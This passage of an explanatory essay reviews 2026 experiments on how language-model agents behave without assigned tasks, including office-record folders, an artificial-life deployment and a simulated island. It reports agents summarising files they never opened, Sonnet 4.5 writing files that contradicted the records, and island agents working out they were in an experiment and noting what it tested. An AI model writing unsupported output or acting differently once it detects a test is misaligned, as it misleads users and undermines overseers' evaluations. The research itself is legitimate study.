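*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) builds four such settings from the paperwork of public services: a city budget round in which residents propose projects, staff planning for hospital wards, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each is a folder of records, procedures, schedules and notes about the people involved. The records contain problems that need attention, such as a review awaiting a decision or figures that don't match, and the researchers can check any solution against the files.

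Nothing in the folder changes unless the agent changes it, and no replies or timers prompt the agent to act. Suppose that on its thirtieth turn, an agent writes a memo about an unfinished review. In a real office, or on Moltbook, a new message might have prompted the memo. In the static folder, it can only have come from the opening prompt, the model, random sampling and the files the agent chose to open. Kozachek and Srivastava argue that this lets them attribute the action to the agent.

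The argument works for outside events, but a file can prompt an action too. A line that lists a review as pending could lead the agent to write a memo, much as an email could, but the agent had to open that file and pick out that line from everything else it had read. The design therefore isolates the agent's selection of information. The two researchers acknowledge that an agent that mostly responds to events will look less active here than in a real office.

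The experiment used ten models and four prompts. Three prompts let the model choose what to do: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Each model ran 15 times with each prompt in each setting, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

### Reading without acting

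With the open prompts, agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a document or took on a task of their own choosing in only 18.7 percent. With the explicit task, they read the records in 50.0 percent of runs and produced something in 86.0 percent. Many therefore wrote a summary of files they had not opened. Some may have taken the prompt as a request for a list of the files, which they could have written without opening any.

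Even 18.7 percent is generous, because it counts an empty file as a product. By a stricter measure, 9.3 percent of the open-ended runs ended with a file whose checkable contents matched the records. Another 6.3 percent ended with only filler, such as a file that said "hello world", and 1.4 percent ended with a file that contradicted the records. The remaining 83 percent wrote no file. Apertus 8B, a small open model, produced something in 90 percent of its open-ended runs, but more than half of its runs ended with only filler.

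The agents were rarely idle. They spent 84.1 percent of all turns exploring, and about a third of that exploration was re-reading. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns and ended by opening the introductory file it had read on its first turn. An agent can stay active without making much use of information, just as Claude still spoke fluently after Anthropic researchers removed much of its J-space.

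Kozachek and Srivastava later added a fifth prompt: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." It resembles an instruction that a busy manager might give, since it points to the material without naming a task. With this prompt, nine of the models named at least one pending problem in 59 percent of their runs and worked on one in 3.1 percent. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one in 87 percent. These are the results for six of the ten models, in percent of 60 runs each:

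| Model | Named a pending problem | Worked on one | Wrote that it needed an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 100 | 0 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 2 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 20 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 87 | 97 |

Sonnet 4.5 was also the only model whose runs with this prompt ended with a file that contradicted the records, which happened in 35 percent of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because Sonnet 4.5 ran inside Claude Code, while the other models used the researchers' own scaffold. But Sonnet 4.5 acted even without being told that something needed doing. When the researchers repeated the budget setting with the prompt "Do what you want.", it wrote a file with checkable contents in 13 of 15 runs, though six of those files contained errors.

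### The same models without records

If the agents were using what they read, giving them something to read should change what they do. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their open-ended runs, in which the agents had records to read, with earlier runs in which the same ten models had a nearly empty folder. The agents produced something in 18.7 percent of the runs with records and 16.0 percent of the runs with a nearly empty folder, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

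Individual models changed substantially in opposite directions, and these changes offset each other in the average. The records evidently made a difference for Claude Sonnet 4, which produced something in 32.2 percent of runs with them and 10.7 percent without, and for Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from none to 18.3 percent. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3 to 33.9 percent, but its output was mostly filler, so it seems to have been writing files regardless of what was in the folder.

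Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in either setting. Its result in the empty folder shows little, because more than half of its turns there were commands that the software couldn't read. With records present, it issued almost no faulty commands and still wrote nothing.

The models that produced the most in the empty folder were largely the ones that produced the most when they had records, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was only 0.19 for how often the models read files before acting. The empty folder held just two files worth reading, so it was a poor test of whether a model would look for information.

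Agents wrote that they needed an instruction in 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs with records, but in only 1.2 percent of those without. They had no task in either case, so lacking a task was not enough on its own to make them ask for one.

### Why most of them held back

GLM-4.5-Air is the clearest case of an agent that has information and does not use it. In all 60 of its runs with the fifth prompt, it named a pending problem, but it did not work on any of them. GLM is more like the man with the lawn mower, who needed his son to say something before he began, than like a patient with blindsight, who can't say what is in his blind field.

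The experiment lacks a check that Engländer and colleagues made when they left solutions in agents' folders. None of the five prompts told an agent to solve a particular pending problem, so it is unknown how many of the nine models could have solved one. Writing a short summary is easier than resolving a gap in a hospital's staffing figures. Llama 3.1 8B never named a problem, so it may not have recognised any.

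Another explanation is deference. Developers train chat models to find out what the user wants and do that, so a model may not act on someone else's records until asked. This would explain why models made so many statements about needing an instruction when the folder held records. An empty folder contains nobody else's records, so this reason to wait would not apply.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, provide evidence that training gives models a habit of asking the user for a topic. They gave 16 open models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's think step by step." In the usual chat format, which marks the text as a user's message, the models often asked what the user would like to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute this to the training that models receive after learning to predict text. Without the chat format, the same models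 wrote at length about algorithms, fiction, religion and many other subjects.

The models had the same weights both times, so they were able to continue without a topic, and the chat format often led them to ask for one. But continuing a text involves much less than taking on a piece of work, and about 7 percent of the free-running texts broke down into long repetitions.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the deference itself in a longer experiment. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks on a modified version of OpenClaw, with internet access and no assigned task. The models were newer and included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Heartbeats woke the agents, and the researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves, so what an agent had found could affect when it next ran.

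At first the agents did little except reply to people and to one another. OpenClaw's default instructions included the line "You have no independent goals" and encouraged the agents to stay silent when there was nothing to do. In late April the researchers deleted both instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The researchers also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read. The number of spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

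Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of their other changes, because they kept rebuilding the system as it ran. Their measure of spontaneity is also loose. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a late answer or any remark after a heartbeat could qualify. The new wording also told the agent that it is a living thing, which gave it a role to play as well as removing a restraint. The result shows that standing instructions can suppress or encourage unprompted activity, but not what the models would do without either kind of instruction.

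Deference can't be the only obstacle either. Each agent had a budget for its own computing and would stop for good when the money ran out, so it had something to lose. None earned enough to keep going, though one compiled its essays into a book and sold a copy for five dollars. The researchers began paying each agent 15 dollars a day. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding the problems that matter to its own survival.

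The third explanation for the idle runs is that the agents had no way to message a user. Kozachek and Srivastava gave them seven other actions, including reading a file, writing one and finishing, so an agent that would have asked a question counted as doing nothing. Asking can be the right thing to do, as when a new employee with no assigned task finds an undecided budget proposal and would be wise to speak to someone before deciding it.

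This probably accounts for some of the inaction, but not most of it. In more than 60 percent of the runs where the agent wrote no file, it never wrote that it needed an instruction or that it should leave the files alone. A model can be deferential without saying so, but the silence makes it less likely that the agent wanted to ask and couldn't. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it needed an instruction in 97 percent of its runs with the fifth prompt, yet it worked on a problem in nearly all of those runs. Szeider's agents could message someone, and o3 did so less than once per run on average while pursuing its projects.

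Buyers may also want a model that holds back. A European university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants and picked Mistral Small. With the open prompts, that model produced something in only 3.3 percent of runs, but none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

### Newer models on an island

Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's models date from 2024 or 2025, several are small, and none is among the leading models of late 2026, so their results don't establish what stronger agents would do. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models. The researchers put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each, and also ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a text description of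 where everything was and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its saved notes.

The Opus agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Individual agents differed a good deal. Eight reached the island's highest point, while one never stepped onto a raised platform and instead drew a figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

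Some of what the agents did is good evidence that they can use information without being asked. One agent had recorded a run of 50 juggling catches. It later checked the timings unprompted, found them too short for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump. The designers had not known this was possible, because an AI programming tool had added the rule while writing the simulator. In early trials without proper isolation, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began taking notes on what it was testing.

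The notes also affected what the agents did later. When Cloos and colleagues gave the agents specific goals, those with 30 hours of notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for those with blank notes. The researchers then went through one agent's notes and deleted every mention of breaking the rock to make more cubes. That agent then built an average of two five-block towers, down from six, and its scores on the other goals did not change.

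These agents were given a lot of encouragement, however. A file told each one that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. To see how much that mattered, Cloos and colleagues also ran five Opus agents without the file and with shorter instructions, but they kept the software that prompted the agents to continue. The agents often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time the software sent a message asking them not to stop and to continue doing whatever they wanted. Without the hourly resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Some patients with auto-activation deficit likewise become inactive when stimulation stops.

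The island also gives agents less to be careful about than the office does, since nobody owns the cubes and a toppled tower harms no one. If deference holds agents back, they should act more freely on the island, and they did. But the models, the instructions and the length of the runs also differed, so deference may not explain the result. A more informative test would put Opus 4.7 in the budget office with only the instruction "Do what you want."

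### Whether "Do what you want" disqualifies the result

An agent that does anything after reading "Do what you want." has in a sense obeyed, and so have the volunteers in the button-pressing experiments. If having a prompt were enough to disqualify a result, no experiment on a language model could show initiative.

The prompt can't explain the differences between models in these experiments, because the opening context stays the same while the weights change. Given the same three open prompts, Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any of its runs, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90 percent. Given Szeider's instructions, o3 turned to ant algorithms and Opus 4.1 to the Ship of Theseus.

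The wording of the prompts may well explain why both groups of agents kept themselves busy. Szeider told the agent that it "must proactively choose what to explore", and the island agents read that they loved exploring. The prompt "You have no assigned task." contains no request, and most agents that read it or one of the other two open prompts wrote nothing.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect what models do. Kozachek and Srivastava tried four rewordings on two models. Llama's files always contained only filler, and Qwen's, when it wrote any, agreed with the records. But the rate at which Llama produced files ranged from 30 to 100 percent. In the college setting, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs with the original prompt, "Do what you want." It did so in none of the runs with one rewording and in all of them with another. Any single percentage from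 such an experiment therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt.

A consistent tendency toward one topic also doesn't show that a model wants anything. Opus 4.1's focus on philosophy in three runs isn't necessarily the steering that Birhane and McGann expected from models with something at stake. Kwon and Zou found equally distinctive tendencies in models that were merely continuing text. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, often produced multiple-choice exam questions, probably because their training data contained many of them.

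Because the model was given a prompt, these experiments can't show that a model can start by itself. The prompt is much less of a problem when the question is whether a model can choose what to work on. Sonnet 4.5 had about ten files of records and an instruction that mentioned none of the problems in them, and in most runs it found a problem and started working on it.
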